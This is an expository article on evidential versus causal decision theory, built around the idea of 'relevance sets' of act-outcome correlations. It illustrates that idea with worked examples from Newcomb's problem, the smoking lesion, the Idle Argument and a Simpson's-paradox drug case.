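# Relevance sets in decision theory: which correlations between acts and outcomes should guide choice

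## Acts, evidence and causes: the background

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when the results of each choice are uncertain. In its leading theories, the agent should weight the value of each possible outcome of an act by how likely that outcome is if the agent does the act, then choose the act with the highest total. The theories disagree about what "how likely that outcome is if the agent does the act" means. An act can make an outcome more likely by causing it, or it can merely be a sign of the outcome, as a falling barometer is a sign of rain but doesn't cause it. Evidential decision theory (EDT) counts signs as well as causes when evaluating an act, while causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act would cause. The correlations between acts and outcomes that a theory counts make up its relevance set.

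### Expected value

An act is anything the agent can choose to do. An outcome is a way things could turn out, in enough detail to settle whatever the agent cares about. The agent's credence in a proposition is their degree of belief in it, a probability P between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true), and the utility U of an outcome is a number for how much the agent wants it. The expected value of an act A is then the average utility of its possible outcomes O1 to On, with their probabilities as weights:

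EV(A) = P(O1 if A) × U(O1) + … + P(On if A) × U(On)

The "if" follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, which uses a similar expression for the probability of a state of the world if one performs an act. This "if" is deliberately vague, and EDT and CDT differ mostly in how they make it precise.

The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates expected value with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. The student's utilities are 1 for studying and passing, −8 for studying and failing, 5 for passing without studying and −2 for failing without studying. The student is 90% confident of passing after studying and 20% confident of passing otherwise. Studying has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected value of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so the student should study.

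One act dominates another when it does better in every possible state of the world, but dominance is a reason to choose an act only if the states are independent of what the agent does. Not studying is better if the student is going to pass (5 against 1) and if the student is going to fail (−2 against −8). This does not justify not studying, because passing and failing are not independent of the act. "Independent" has two readings. States are probabilistically independent of the acts if learning which act the agent does leaves the credence in each state unchanged. They are causally independent if the act has no influence on which state obtains. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* locates the difference between the two theories in which kind of independence dominance reasoning needs: EDT requires probabilistic independence and CDT causal independence. Both theories reject the dominance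 argument in the exam case, since studying is both evidence of passing and a cause of it.

### Conditioning and intervening

The probability of O conditional on A, P(O|A), is the credence the agent should have in O on the supposition that A is true. It is defined as P(O and A) / P(A), for any A whose probability is not zero. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and the agent gives each possibility a credence of 0.5. The probability that the first toss lands heads is 0.75, and the probability that the first two tosses both land heads is 0.625. The probability of heads on the second toss, conditional on heads on the first, is therefore 0.625 / 0.75, or about 0.83, up from 0.75. The first toss does not affect the second, but it is evidence about which coin is being tossed.

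The probability of O under an intervention, P(O|do A), is the probability O would have if something from outside made A happen. The computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed the "do" notation, and epidemiologists have adopted it because many correlations in their field disappear under intervention. *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation* gives the example of stained fingers, which predict lung cancer because they are a sign of smoking. Scrubbing off the stains does not change the risk. So P(cancer|stains) differs from P(cancer|no stains), while P(cancer|do stains) equals P(cancer|do no stains).

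To calculate the probability under an intervention one needs a causal model. Its usual picture is a diagram in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from each variable to those it directly influences. Galles and Pearl, in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (1995, posted online in 2013), use a garden. The season influences whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler both influence whether the pavement is wet, and a wet pavement may be slippery. The probability of any complete state of the garden is a product with one factor per variable:

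P(season) × P(rain|season) × P(sprinkler|season) × P(wet|rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery|wet)

Now somebody turns the sprinkler on. Galles and Pearl replace the equation that makes the sprinkler depend on the season with "sprinkler = on". The third factor drops out of the product, the remaining factors stay as they were with the sprinkler set to "on", and the arrow from season to sprinkler disappears from the diagram. According to *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026), the operation removes all the arrows that enter the variable one intervenes on, and no others. The arrow from sprinkler to pavement remains, so the pavement still gets wet, but one can no longer infer the season from the sprinkler. A passer-by who sees the sprinkler running can conclude that the season is probably dry and that it probably has not rained, but the person who has just turned it on cannot conclude either from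 the fact that it is running.

In the garden, the season is a common cause of rain and the sprinkler: it influences both, which makes them correlated. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives a nearly minimal example. A variable U is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. Two other variables, X and Y, each copy U, and there is no arrow between them. Then P(Y=1|X=1) is 1, because observing X reveals U. But P(Y=1|do X=1) is only p, because forcing X to be 1 does not change U or Y. The common cause also screens X off from Y, meaning that once U is known, learning X gives no further information about Y.

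A pair of formulas makes the comparison general. Let L be a factor that may influence both the act and the outcome, and let l stand for each value it can take. Then

P(O|A) = sum over l of P(O|A, l) × P(l|A)

P(O|do A) = sum over l of P(O|A, l) × P(l)

The first is ordinary probability theory. The second is a standard result, used by Galles and Pearl, that holds if L is not an effect of the act and accounts for every route between act and outcome that begins with an arrow into the act. The two differ only in their weights, because conditioning updates the agent's credence in the background factor on the act, while intervening leaves that credence unchanged. Where no common cause or other such route connects act and outcome, the two probabilities are equal, so most everyday decisions don't require a choice between them.

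### The two formulas

Putting each kind of probability in place of the vague "P(O if A)" produces the two theories:

EDT: V(A) = sum over outcomes of P(O|A) × U(O)

CDT: V(A) = sum over outcomes of P(O|do A) × U(O)

Statisticians use an equivalent notation. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) defines an EDT agent as one who maximises E(U|A=a), the expected utility given that the act is a, and a CDT agent as one who maximises E(U(a)), the expected utility if an intervention were to set the act to a. Both expectations come from the agent's own model of the situation, which may be wrong, as neither theory requires the agent to know the true chances.

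CDT also has a version without the do-operator, which is often easier to use by hand. Let K be a full hypothesis about everything the agent cares about but cannot influence, and about how the other things the agent cares about depend on the act. The value of A is the sum over all K of P(K) × U(K and A). The act does not change the weights P(K), because they are unconditional credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits versions of this formula to Brian Skyrms and David Lewis and notes that the various forms of CDT agree on cases that meet their background assumptions. The two standard test cases, Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, meet those assumptions.

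### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000. An opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and the agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows this setup but not which forecast the predictor made.

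| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the agent cares only about money, in proportion to the amount, and is 99% confident that the forecast is right whichever choice it concerns. The probability of the million is then 0.99 conditional on one-boxing and 0.01 conditional on two-boxing. EDT gives

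one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

and the EDT agent takes one box.

CDT uses the causal diagram to evaluate each option. In the usual version of the problem, the predictor examined the agent's brain the night before. The brain state is a common cause of the choice and the forecast, and the forecast determines the contents of the box. No arrow runs from the choice to the forecast, which came first. Intervening on the choice removes the arrow from the brain state to the choice, so the probability of the million stays at the agent's existing credence, q. One-boxing is therefore worth $1,000,000 × q, and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000. If q is 0.5, for example, the values are $500,000 and $501,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so the CDT agent takes both boxes without needing to settle on a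 value for q.

The theories can diverge even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If the predictor's accuracy is a, then EDT makes the two acts equal when $1,000,000 × a = $1,001,000 × (1 − a) + $1,000 × a, which gives a = 0.5005. *Scientific American* ran the puzzle in 1973, and the philosopher Robert Nozick reviewed readers' letters about it in Martin Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). He reported that many readers had found the same threshold. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. The other writers proposed ways to cheat or thought the set-up was impossible.

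Nozick's review also shows that dominance can depend on how the states are described. The columns of the table above, "million" and "empty", are causally independent of the choice but not probabilistically independent of it. Redrawing the table with the columns "forecast right" and "forecast wrong" gives $1,000 or $1,001,000 for two-boxing and $1,000,000 or $0 for one-boxing, so neither act dominates. These new columns are probabilistically independent of the choice, at 99% and 1% either way, but not causally independent of it, because the forecast is already fixed and the choice makes it right or wrong. This is the exam puzzle again, except that the two readings of "independent" now support different tables.

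### The smoking lesion

The second test case replaces the predictor with a medical condition. Suppose, contrary to fact, that smoking is harmless. A lesion, often a genetic one, disposes people to smoke and also causes cancer, so smokers get cancer more often than non-smokers. An agent must decide whether to smoke without knowing whether they have the lesion. They enjoy smoking but fear cancer far more. The diagram has one arrow from lesion to smoking, one from lesion to cancer, and none between smoking and cancer.

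*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* assigns the case utilities of 1 for smoking without cancer, 0 for neither, −9 for smoking with cancer and −10 for cancer without smoking. Smoking therefore adds 1 with or without cancer, and cancer lowers utility by 10. The agent's credence in cancer is 0.8 conditional on smoking and 0.2 conditional on not smoking. These credences fit an invented population of 100 people in which 50 have the lesion, all of them get cancer, and nobody else does. Of the 50 people with the lesion, 40 smoke, and of the 50 without it, 10 smoke. So 40 of the 50 smokers get cancer, as do 10 of the 50 non-smokers.

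EDT uses those conditional frequencies:

smoke: 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7

abstain: 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

CDT uses the agent's unrevised credence of 0.5 in having the lesion, and hence in cancer, for both acts:

smoke: 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4

abstain: 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5

The EDT agent abstains and the CDT agent smokes. As with the boxes, the causal ranking is the same whatever the starting credence. If the credence in the lesion is c, smoking is worth 1 − 10c and abstaining is worth −10c, so smoking is always better by one unit. The evidential ranking depends on how strong the correlation is. With these utilities, abstaining ranks higher only if the probability of cancer given smoking exceeds the probability given abstaining by more than 0.1.

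The example goes back to the late 1950s, when the statistician R. A. Fisher urged scientists to take seriously the hypothesis that a gene inclines people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. In *Decision*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey works through Fisher's hypothesis with less extreme figures. The smoker's credence in having the bad form of the gene is 0.3. People with that form smoke with probability 0.9 and get cancer with probability 0.2, and for everyone else the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01. The probability of cancer is 0.093 conditional on smoking and 0.025 conditional on not smoking. Under an intervention, it is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.067 for both acts.

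On Jeffrey's utilities, quitting beats continuing by 1.8 units while the smoker is unsure about the gene. If the smoker became certain of having the bad form, continuing would lead by 4.2, and if they became certain of having the good form, it would lead by 4.96. The preference reverses in both cases because the gene screens smoking off from cancer, so once the smoker knows which form they have, smoking gives no further evidence about cancer. Some defenders of EDT hold that a smoker's own craving can screen off smoking just as a genetic test would. *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend 2022) uses these diagrams to set out this idea, known as the tickle defence.

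### Where the split came from

Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision* (1965) ranked acts by expected utility conditional on the act, without using any notion of cause, and is the classic statement of what later became EDT. The physicist William Newcomb had by then devised his puzzle, and Nozick published it in 1969 as a conflict between maximising expected utility and choosing the dominant act. Nozick also described a case similar to the smoking lesion, in which a man wonders whether to avoid an academic career because a taste for scholarship would be a sign of a fatal inherited disease. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggested replacing the conditional probabilities with probabilities of statements of the form "if I were to do A, then S would obtain". Gibbard and Harper (1978) developed the suggestion in print in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*,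 and distinguished an act's value as news, which conditional probabilities measure, from its efficacy in attaining the agent's goals. Skyrms (1980) and Lewis (1981) then built causal structure into the hypotheses K, so they did not need the probabilities of such "if I were to" statements. The do-operator came later, from computer science and statistics. In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argued that much of the dispute between evidential and causal theorists is misplaced, because it depends on whether the agent conditions on an event or on an intervention to bring that event about. *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* raises three problems for the do-operator approach and suggests that fixing them leads back to roughly what Lewis and Skyrms had proposed.

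## What a relevance set is

EDT and CDT can disagree even when they start from the same credences and utilities, because they use different correlations in the calculation. Three sets of pairs (A, O), where A is an act and O is an outcome, make the disagreement precise.

The evidential set E contains every act-outcome pair (A, O) for which P(O|A) differs from P(O|not-A), so learning that the agent does A changes the credence in O. The causal set C contains every pair for which P(O|do A) differs from P(O|do not-A), so doing A would change the chance of O. The pair of studying and passing the exam belongs to both sets. In the lesion case, the pair of smoking and cancer belongs to E but not to C.

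The relevance set R depends on the theory as well as on the agent's situation. It contains the act-outcome correlations that the theory allows to affect its evaluation of an act. CDT takes R to be C, and EDT takes R to be E. Much of the dispute between them is then about which R a theory ought to have, and one proposed answer is an ordering:

C ⊆ R ⊆ E

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". The lower bound, C ⊆ R, means that every causal correlation belongs in the relevance set. The upper bound, R ⊆ E, means that only evidential correlations belong there. Both bounds can hold only if C ⊆ E. This is normally true, but it fails when a common cause exactly offsets an act's effect. The bounds exclude some theories but don't determine which of the rest is correct. CDT has the smallest relevance set they permit and EDT has the largest. If E contains n correlations that are not causal, 2ⁿ different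 sets satisfy both bounds.

Negligence means leaving out of the relevance set a correlation that belongs there, and superstition means including one that doesn't. These labels are for convenience, and they describe faults in a theory of choice, not false beliefs. Someone who thinks a dance brings rain is superstitious in the ordinary sense, but CDT is not superstitious in this sense when it counts the correlation, because in that person's causal model the dance does raise the chance of rain. An agent with no false beliefs can also commit superstition as defined here. If causal theorists are right about the smoking lesion case, an EDT agent who gives up smoking does so, despite knowing that smoking is harmless.

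In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) make the same two criticisms in different terms, accusing EDT of treating spurious correlations as relevant to decisions and CDT of treating relevant ones as spurious. Each criticism presupposes a view about which correlations are relevant, so a defender of either theory can accept the definitions and reject the criticism.

### Turning the set into a calculation

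Evaluating an act requires more than a list of correlations. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* puts the dispute in a form that is easier to calculate with, as a dispute about which facts to hold fixed when comparing acts. Holding a fact fixed means giving it the same probability whichever act one is considering, and so ignoring any evidence the act would provide about it.

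Let K be a partition of the possibilities, that is, a list of hypotheses k of which exactly one is true. The value of an act is then

U(A) = sum over k of P(k) × [sum over o of P(o|A, k) × V(A, o)]

where V(A, o) is the value of doing A with outcome o. The inner sum treats k as known and uses ordinary conditional probabilities. The outer sum averages the results, weighting each hypothesis by the agent's present credence in it. Those weights are what keep K fixed. If one used P(k|A) in place of P(k), the whole expression would reduce to the sum of P(o|A) × V(A, o), which is EDT's formula, whatever the partition. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, accordingly describes EDT as free to use any partition with conditional weights, and CDT as restricted to hypotheses over which the agent has no control, with unconditional weights.

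The weights are unconditional in every case, so the theories differ only in which partition they use. EDT uses the trivial partition, which holds nothing fixed because its single cell is certain to be true. CDT uses a partition whose cells are hypotheses about how outcomes depend causally on the act, which Lewis called dependency hypotheses. Newcomb's problem has two of these, one for each possible content of the opaque box.

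As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, Skyrms's version has the same double sum, but its cells specify the factors outside the agent's influence. The difference seldom matters. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow proves that two partitions give every act the same value if one subdivides the other, each cell together with an act settles the chances of the outcomes, and the agent's credences match those chances.

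Other partitions can change how the acts rank. At one extreme, the possibilities within each cell are all equally good. The cell then settles how well things turn out, so every act gets the same value and the relevance set is in effect empty. Lewis noticed this problem and avoided it by allowing only dependency hypotheses as cells.

The forum discussion *Decision theory and partition dependence* gives a subtler case, using the redrawn columns of Newcomb's problem, "forecast right" and "forecast wrong", as the partition. The formula then gives the same figures as EDT for a 99% accurate predictor and favours one box, because holding the accuracy fixed makes the forecast vary with the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that CDT can keep its verdict even with these columns if it weights each one by the probability that it would obtain if the agent were to do the act. The causal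 information must therefore be in either the partition or the probabilities.

What counts as fixed also depends on the options. *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (2013) defines the fixed set for a group of decisions as the variables that do not change with them. In its example, a smoker's genotype is fixed if the only decision is whether to smoke, but not if the smoker can also choose a retroviral therapy that alters genes.

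### An example in which the verdict flips twice

Suppose act A causes a gain of 2, and the alternative, not-A, is to do nothing. A is also a sign of a gene that lowers its bearer's payoff by 10. The agent's credence in having the gene is 0.6 given A and 0.3 given not-A. Elsewhere, a copy of the agent faces the same choice, and the agent receives 4 if the copy does A. The agent's credence that the copy does A is 0.9 given that the agent does A and 0.1 given that the agent does not. The agent's act influences neither the gene nor the copy.

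The advantage of A over not-A depends on how many of these correlations one counts:

the effect alone: +2

the effect and the gene: 2 − 10 × (0.6 − 0.3) = −1

the effect, the gene and the copy: −1 + 4 × (0.9 − 0.1) = +2.2

The agent should do A on the first count, refrain on the second and do A on the third. A fourth possibility is to count the copy but not the gene, which gives 2 + 3.2 = +5.2. The two bounds allow only these four relevance sets, since E contains two non-causal correlations.

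Each set corresponds to a partition if the gene and the copy's act are independent given the agent's own act.

| What the theory holds fixed | What it counts | Advantage of A |
|---|---|---|
| The gene and the copy's act | The effect | +2 |
| The copy's act | The effect and the gene | −1 |
| The gene | The effect and the copy | +5.2 |
| Nothing | The effect, the gene and the copy | +2.2 |

To apply the formula to the second row, let q be the agent's present credence that the copy does A. Then U(A) = 2 − 10 × 0.6 + 4q = 4q − 4, and U(not-A) = −10 × 0.3 + 4q = 4q − 3. The copy adds 4q to both, so A is worse by 1 whatever q is.

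CDT (first row) and EDT (last row) both recommend A, but a theory with a relevance set between theirs rejects it. So an intermediate theory can disagree with the two main theories even when they agree with each other. CDT and EDT can also agree when neither has the right relevance set. If the copy should count and the gene should not, CDT is negligent and EDT is superstitious, but both still recommend the right act. In that case, the theory in the second row makes both errors and recommends the wrong act.

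The proviso about independence matters because a real copy would probably share the gene. Suppose that once the agent knows the copy's act, their own act gives no further evidence about the gene. This is consistent with all the figures above if the agent's credence in the gene is 0.6375 given that the copy does A and 0.2625 given that it doesn't. Holding the copy's act fixed then removes the correlation with the gene as well, and the advantage of A becomes +2 instead of −1. So a theorist who wants to count the gene but not the copy can't simply hold the copy's act fixed.

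### Strengths and routes

A relevance set specifies only whether a correlation counts, but the verdict also depends on how large the correlation is. In the example, counting the gene makes the agent reject A only if A raises the credence in the gene by more than 0.2, because 10 × 0.2 equals the gain of 2. If the two credences were 0.6 and 0.45, A would still have an advantage of 0.5, so the agent would do A whether or not the gene counted.

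The case is harder when an act-outcome pair belongs to both C and E but with different strengths. For example, we can add a small real harm to Jeffrey's figures for Fisher's hypothesis, so that smoking raises everyone's probability of cancer by 0.02. The probability of cancer given smoking rises from 0.093 to 0.113 and stays at 0.025 given not smoking, a difference of 0.088. The interventional probabilities, which were equal, become 0.087 for smoking and 0.067 for not smoking, a difference of 0.02. The pair of smoking and cancer is now in both C and E, but the extra risk EDT assigns to smoking is more than four times what CDT assigns, and the sets don't record this difference.

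One repair is to count routes instead of pairs. In the causal diagram, one route runs from smoking to cancer, and another runs back from smoking to the gene and then forward to cancer. EDT counts both routes and CDT counts only the first. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) places the whole difference in the causal network. CDT cuts the arrows into the decision, EDT leaves them in place, and both then calculate expected utility the same way.

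*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) likewise depicts EDT, CDT and functional decision theory (FDT) as three operations on a graph of Newcomb's problem. FDT ranks the possible outputs of the agent's decision procedure instead of individual acts. According to *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), FDT, like CDT, preserves some correlations and breaks others, but it intervenes on the procedure's output rather than on the physical act.

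Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* uses a still more general template. The value of A is the sum over outcomes of Cr_A(O) × V(O), where Cr_A is the agent's probability function on the supposition that they do A. The theories disagree about which function that is. Since Cr_A assigns a number to every outcome, it specifies how much each correlation counts as well as whether it does. The partition formula covers the theories for which Cr_A(O) is the sum over k of P(k) × P(O|A, k). A relevance set is best understood as a summary of Cr_A that is useful for asking whether a theory counts the gene or the copy at all, but too coarse to determine the theory's verdicts.

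### Dependence that is not causation

C is defined by what would happen if the agent did A and what would happen if they did not. This is not quite the same as what A would cause, and philosophers disagree about whether the difference matters for decision theory. Hedden (2023) argues in *Counterfactual Decision Theory* that one should evaluate an act by the outcomes that would be likely if one performed it, and that this makes counterfactual decision theory a rival of CDT rather than a version of it. Gallow replies that the founders of CDT all accepted counterfactual formulations. On this reading, "causal" refers to influence, meaning whether the agent's choice makes a difference to something, rather than to the relation between a particular event and its effects.

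One relation can hold without the other when an outcome has a backup cause. Suppose the agent wants a window broken, and someone else's rock is already about to break it. If the agent throws too, the agent's rock will deflect the other one and break the window itself. The throw would cause the breakage, but the window breaks either way, and throwing takes effort. Both P(break|do throw) and P(break|do not throw) are 1, so the pair is not in C. Hedden and Gallow agree that the agent has no reason to throw. They disagree only about whether that verdict departs from the guiding idea of CDT.

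An outcome can also depend on an act that doesn't cause it. In another of Hedden's cases, someone has an hour before dinner and cares only about going for a walk and getting cake instead of jello. Dinner is already prepared. The walk is not an effect of itself, so a theory that counted only effects would miss its value. Gallow answers that Lewis's formula evaluates the act together with the hypothesis, so the value of the walk is already included. If having both is worth 4, having one is worth 2, having neither is worth 0, and cake and jello are equally likely, then walking is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 and staying at home is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. In the terms used here, P(walk|do walk) is 1 and P(walk|do not walk) is 0, so the pair is in C although neither member causes the other. C is therefore a set of counterfactual dependences, most of which are causal.

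Counterfactual dependence also has to be assessed at a particular time. Take a Newcomb agent whose credence that the million is in the opaque box is 0.5. Before choosing, they have the same credence in "if I took only the opaque box, I would get the million". Suppose they then take only that box and condition on having done so. The conditional is now true exactly when the million is there, so their credence in it rises to P(million|one box), which is 0.99. Fusco's *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* presents this collapse as a problem for the debate between EDT and counterfactual versions of CDT. The gap between C and E exists in the agent's credences during deliberation and closes once they learn what they have done.

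The most difficult cases come from logical entailment. Hedden describes an agent choosing between two bets on Q, the proposition that the initial state of the universe and the laws of nature together entail that the agent takes bet A. The agent is almost certain that the laws are deterministic.

| | Q true | Q false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | +$1 | −$10 |
| Bet B | +$10 (impossible) | −$1 |

Nobody can take bet B while Q is true, so bet B is sure to lose $1, and bet A is almost sure to win $1. Yet bet B is better in both columns if one holds Q fixed. Hedden argues that Lewis's theory would hold Q fixed, because the initial state and the laws are beyond the agent's causal control. Gallow disagrees, because a dependency hypothesis must be compatible with every available act, and Q is not compatible with bet B. Gallow adds that every version of CDT recommends bet A if one accepts that the microscopic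 past would have been slightly different had the agent chosen differently. The calculation is more complicated for philosophers who hold the whole past fixed.

In the held-fixed formula, P(o|B, Q) is undefined, because the agent gives B and Q together zero credence and calculating it would mean dividing by zero. The same problem arises in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where the agent gives zero credence to taking both boxes and finding the million. A causal theorist can still assign that combination a payoff of $1,001,000, because it is consistent. No payoff can be assigned to bet B together with Q, because they contradict each other. A theory that evaluates both acts must therefore let Q vary with the choice, even if it counts no other correlation of this kind.

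An exact copy of the agent can be described either as a second body that has always behaved like the agent's or as a second run of the same function on the same input. "I do A and my copy does not" is consistent under the first description but contradictory under the second, provided both runs are correct. Soares and Levinstein base FDT on the second description. They hold that runs of the same function must match for logical reasons, so they count the copy's act as depending on the agent's. CDT holds the copy's act fixed because neither body physically influences the other.

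## Why causal correlations must be counted

Defenders of EDT and defenders of CDT both want to respect the lower bound, C ⊆ R. The argument for it has three premises:

1. Agents choose acts for the sake of outcomes.
2. An act contributes to outcomes through its effects.
3. An evaluation that ignores a known effect leaves out part of what the agent is choosing.

The textbook chapter *Decision Theory* starts from roughly the first premise. It says that, given an agent's utilities and credences, decision theory recommends the most effective act for achieving what the agent values. This covers someone who keeps a promise for its own sake, because an outcome includes everything the agent cares about, including whether they kept the promise.

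The second premise is the basis of CDT, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as adopting principles of rational choice that attend to an act's consequences. Evidentialists can accept it too, since they hold that signs matter as well as effects. "Effects" is used here in C's broad sense, which covers whatever would be different if the agent acted otherwise.

The third premise is close to a truism. Someone who chooses between two medicines and ignores the fact that one of them causes blindness has compared only parts of the two options. The premise covers only known effects. An agent who has no idea that the medicine causes blindness is unlucky or ill-informed, but their theory of choice isn't at fault. Counting an effect also doesn't require giving it much weight, since an effect that the agent doesn't care about has zero utility and adds nothing to an option's expected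 utility. Critics of FDT accuse it of ignoring a known effect in a case called Bomb, where the theory tells an agent to take a box that they can see contains a live bomb.

### The Idle Argument

The oldest example of negligence is an argument about fate recorded in Cicero's *De Fato*, which was written soon after Caesar's death in 44 BC and translated by H. Rackham in 1942. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. If you are fated not to recover, you won't, whether or not you call one. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor. Philosophers named this the Idle Argument because anyone who followed it would never do anything.

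The Idle Argument leaves out the effect of calling the doctor on recovery. Suppose recovery is worth 100, the doctor's fee costs 5, and the patient recovers with probability 0.9 if they call the doctor and 0.4 if they don't. If the patient's credence in recovering is held fixed at p, calling is worth 100p − 5 and not calling is worth 100p, so not calling is better by 5 whatever p is. With the effect on recovery included, calling is worth 90 − 5 = 85 and not calling is worth 40. EDT and CDT agree on these figures as long as calling the doctor is not also a sign of something else.

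The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected the argument. Cicero reports his reply that some fated events are simple. If Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, he will die then whatever he does. Other fated events are complex. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, one can't add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman", and Milo can't wrestle at Olympia without an opponent. Calling the doctor and recovering are connected in the same way, so they are fated together. Hildebrandt (2022), in *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism*, points out that the doctor example differs from the others, since patients sometimes recover without a doctor. On Hildebrandt's reading, Chrysippus must mean that an effect is fated together with all the causal factors that were necessary for it in the actual case.

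The mistake lies in the phrase "whether or not you call a doctor". If you are fated to recover, then you will recover, whichever act you actually do. It doesn't follow that you would still recover if you did the other act, because you may be fated to recover through the doctor's treatment. The conclusion needs this second claim, but the premises support only the first. The mistake doesn't depend on fate. Cicero notes that the argument runs equally well with "it has been true from all eternity" in place of "it is fated", and the student who won't study because they will either pass or fail makes the same mistake without mentioning fate or eternity.

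Chrysippus's reply leaves other questions about determinism open. Hildebrandt argues that someone could still ask whether acts are up to us if they are necessary, and whether we can be blamed for them. Alexander of Aphrodisias, a later critic of the Stoics, suggested that believing in determinism is risky because it may make people lazy. These are worries about responsibility and about what it is wise to believe. If a patient knows that the doctor helps, neither worry is a reason to ignore that.

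### The masked drug

The doctor's effect on recovery belongs to both C and E, since calling is both a cause of recovery and evidence of it. The two bounds are compatible only if the same is true of every causal correlation, which is doubtful. People who call doctors are on average sicker than people who don't, so the correlation between treatment and recovery may understate the treatment's effect, or may vanish. Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making*, repeat Judea Pearl's warning that someone who reasoned only from associations would be tempted to stop seeing the doctor to avoid being diagnosed as sick.

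Suppose half of all patients have a severe form of a disease and half have a mild form. Of the severe cases, 75% take a certain drug, and of the mild cases, 25% do. Severe cases recover with probability 0.5 if they take the drug and 0.3 if they don't. For mild cases, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.7. Among 400 patients, the expected numbers are:

| | Take the drug | Of these, recover | Do not take it | Of these, recover |
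|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 150 | 75 (50%) | 50 | 15 (30%) |
| Mild | 50 | 45 (90%) | 150 | 105 (70%) |
| All patients | 200 | 120 (60%) | 200 | 120 (60%) |

The drug adds 0.2 to every patient's chance of recovery, yet takers and non-takers recover at the same rate. Under an intervention, the probability of recovery is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7 with the drug and 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5 without it. So the pair of taking the drug and recovering is in C but not in E. The severity of the disease masks the drug's effect. The probability of a severe case is 0.75 among takers and 0.25 among non-takers, and a severe case lowers the chance of recovery by 0.4. This difference in severity lowers the takers' recovery rate by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which exactly offsets the drug's benefit.

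The two bounds now conflict, because the lower bound requires R to contain this pair and the upper bound requires R to exclude it. EDT, applied to the raw figures, follows the upper bound and recommends against the drug. If recovery is worth 10 and the drug costs 1, EDT values taking it at 6 − 1 = 5 and not taking it at 6. CDT values taking it at 7 − 1 = 6 and not taking it at 5. The drug raises the expected value of recovery by 2 for every patient, severe or mild, at a cost of 1, so following EDT on these figures would be negligent.

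An evidentialist might object to that label. If we count routes between act and outcome instead of act-outcome pairs, EDT does include the drug's effect, but the route through severity cancels it. A causal theorist would then call the error superstition. Under either label, the patient goes without a drug that they know would help them.

Simpson's own data contain a masked cause of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) reproduces statistician E. H. Simpson's 1951 table. Overall, 20 of 40 treated patients and 6 of 12 untreated patients recover, or 50% of each group. But among men, about 61% of the treated and 57% of the untreated recover, and among women, about 44% and 40%. The overall rates are equal because men recover more often than women, and the treated group is mostly female while the untreated group is mostly male. If these frequencies are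 the true probabilities and sex is the only common cause, about 51% of patients would recover if everyone were treated, compared with about 47% if nobody were.

### When the sign reverses

Exact masking requires a coincidence. In the drug example, let s be the proportion of severe cases that take the drug, and 1 − s the proportion of mild cases that do. The difference in recovery between takers and non-takers is then

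0.2 − 0.4 × (2s − 1)

which is zero only when s is 0.75. If s is larger, the difference is negative. With s = 0.9, takers recover with probability 0.54 and non-takers with probability 0.66, although the drug still adds 0.2 for everyone. Statisticians call such reversals Simpson's paradox, a name that also covers cases like the table above, in which an association disappears in the combined figures.

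Reversal is the stronger case against EDT, even though it satisfies C ⊆ E. The pair of taking the drug and recovering is now in both sets, but it has the wrong sign in E, so EDT recommends refusing the drug even if it is free. In the masked case, EDT at least ranked taking a free drug equal to refusing it. A theory can therefore include every causal correlation in its relevance set and still count a benefit as a harm.

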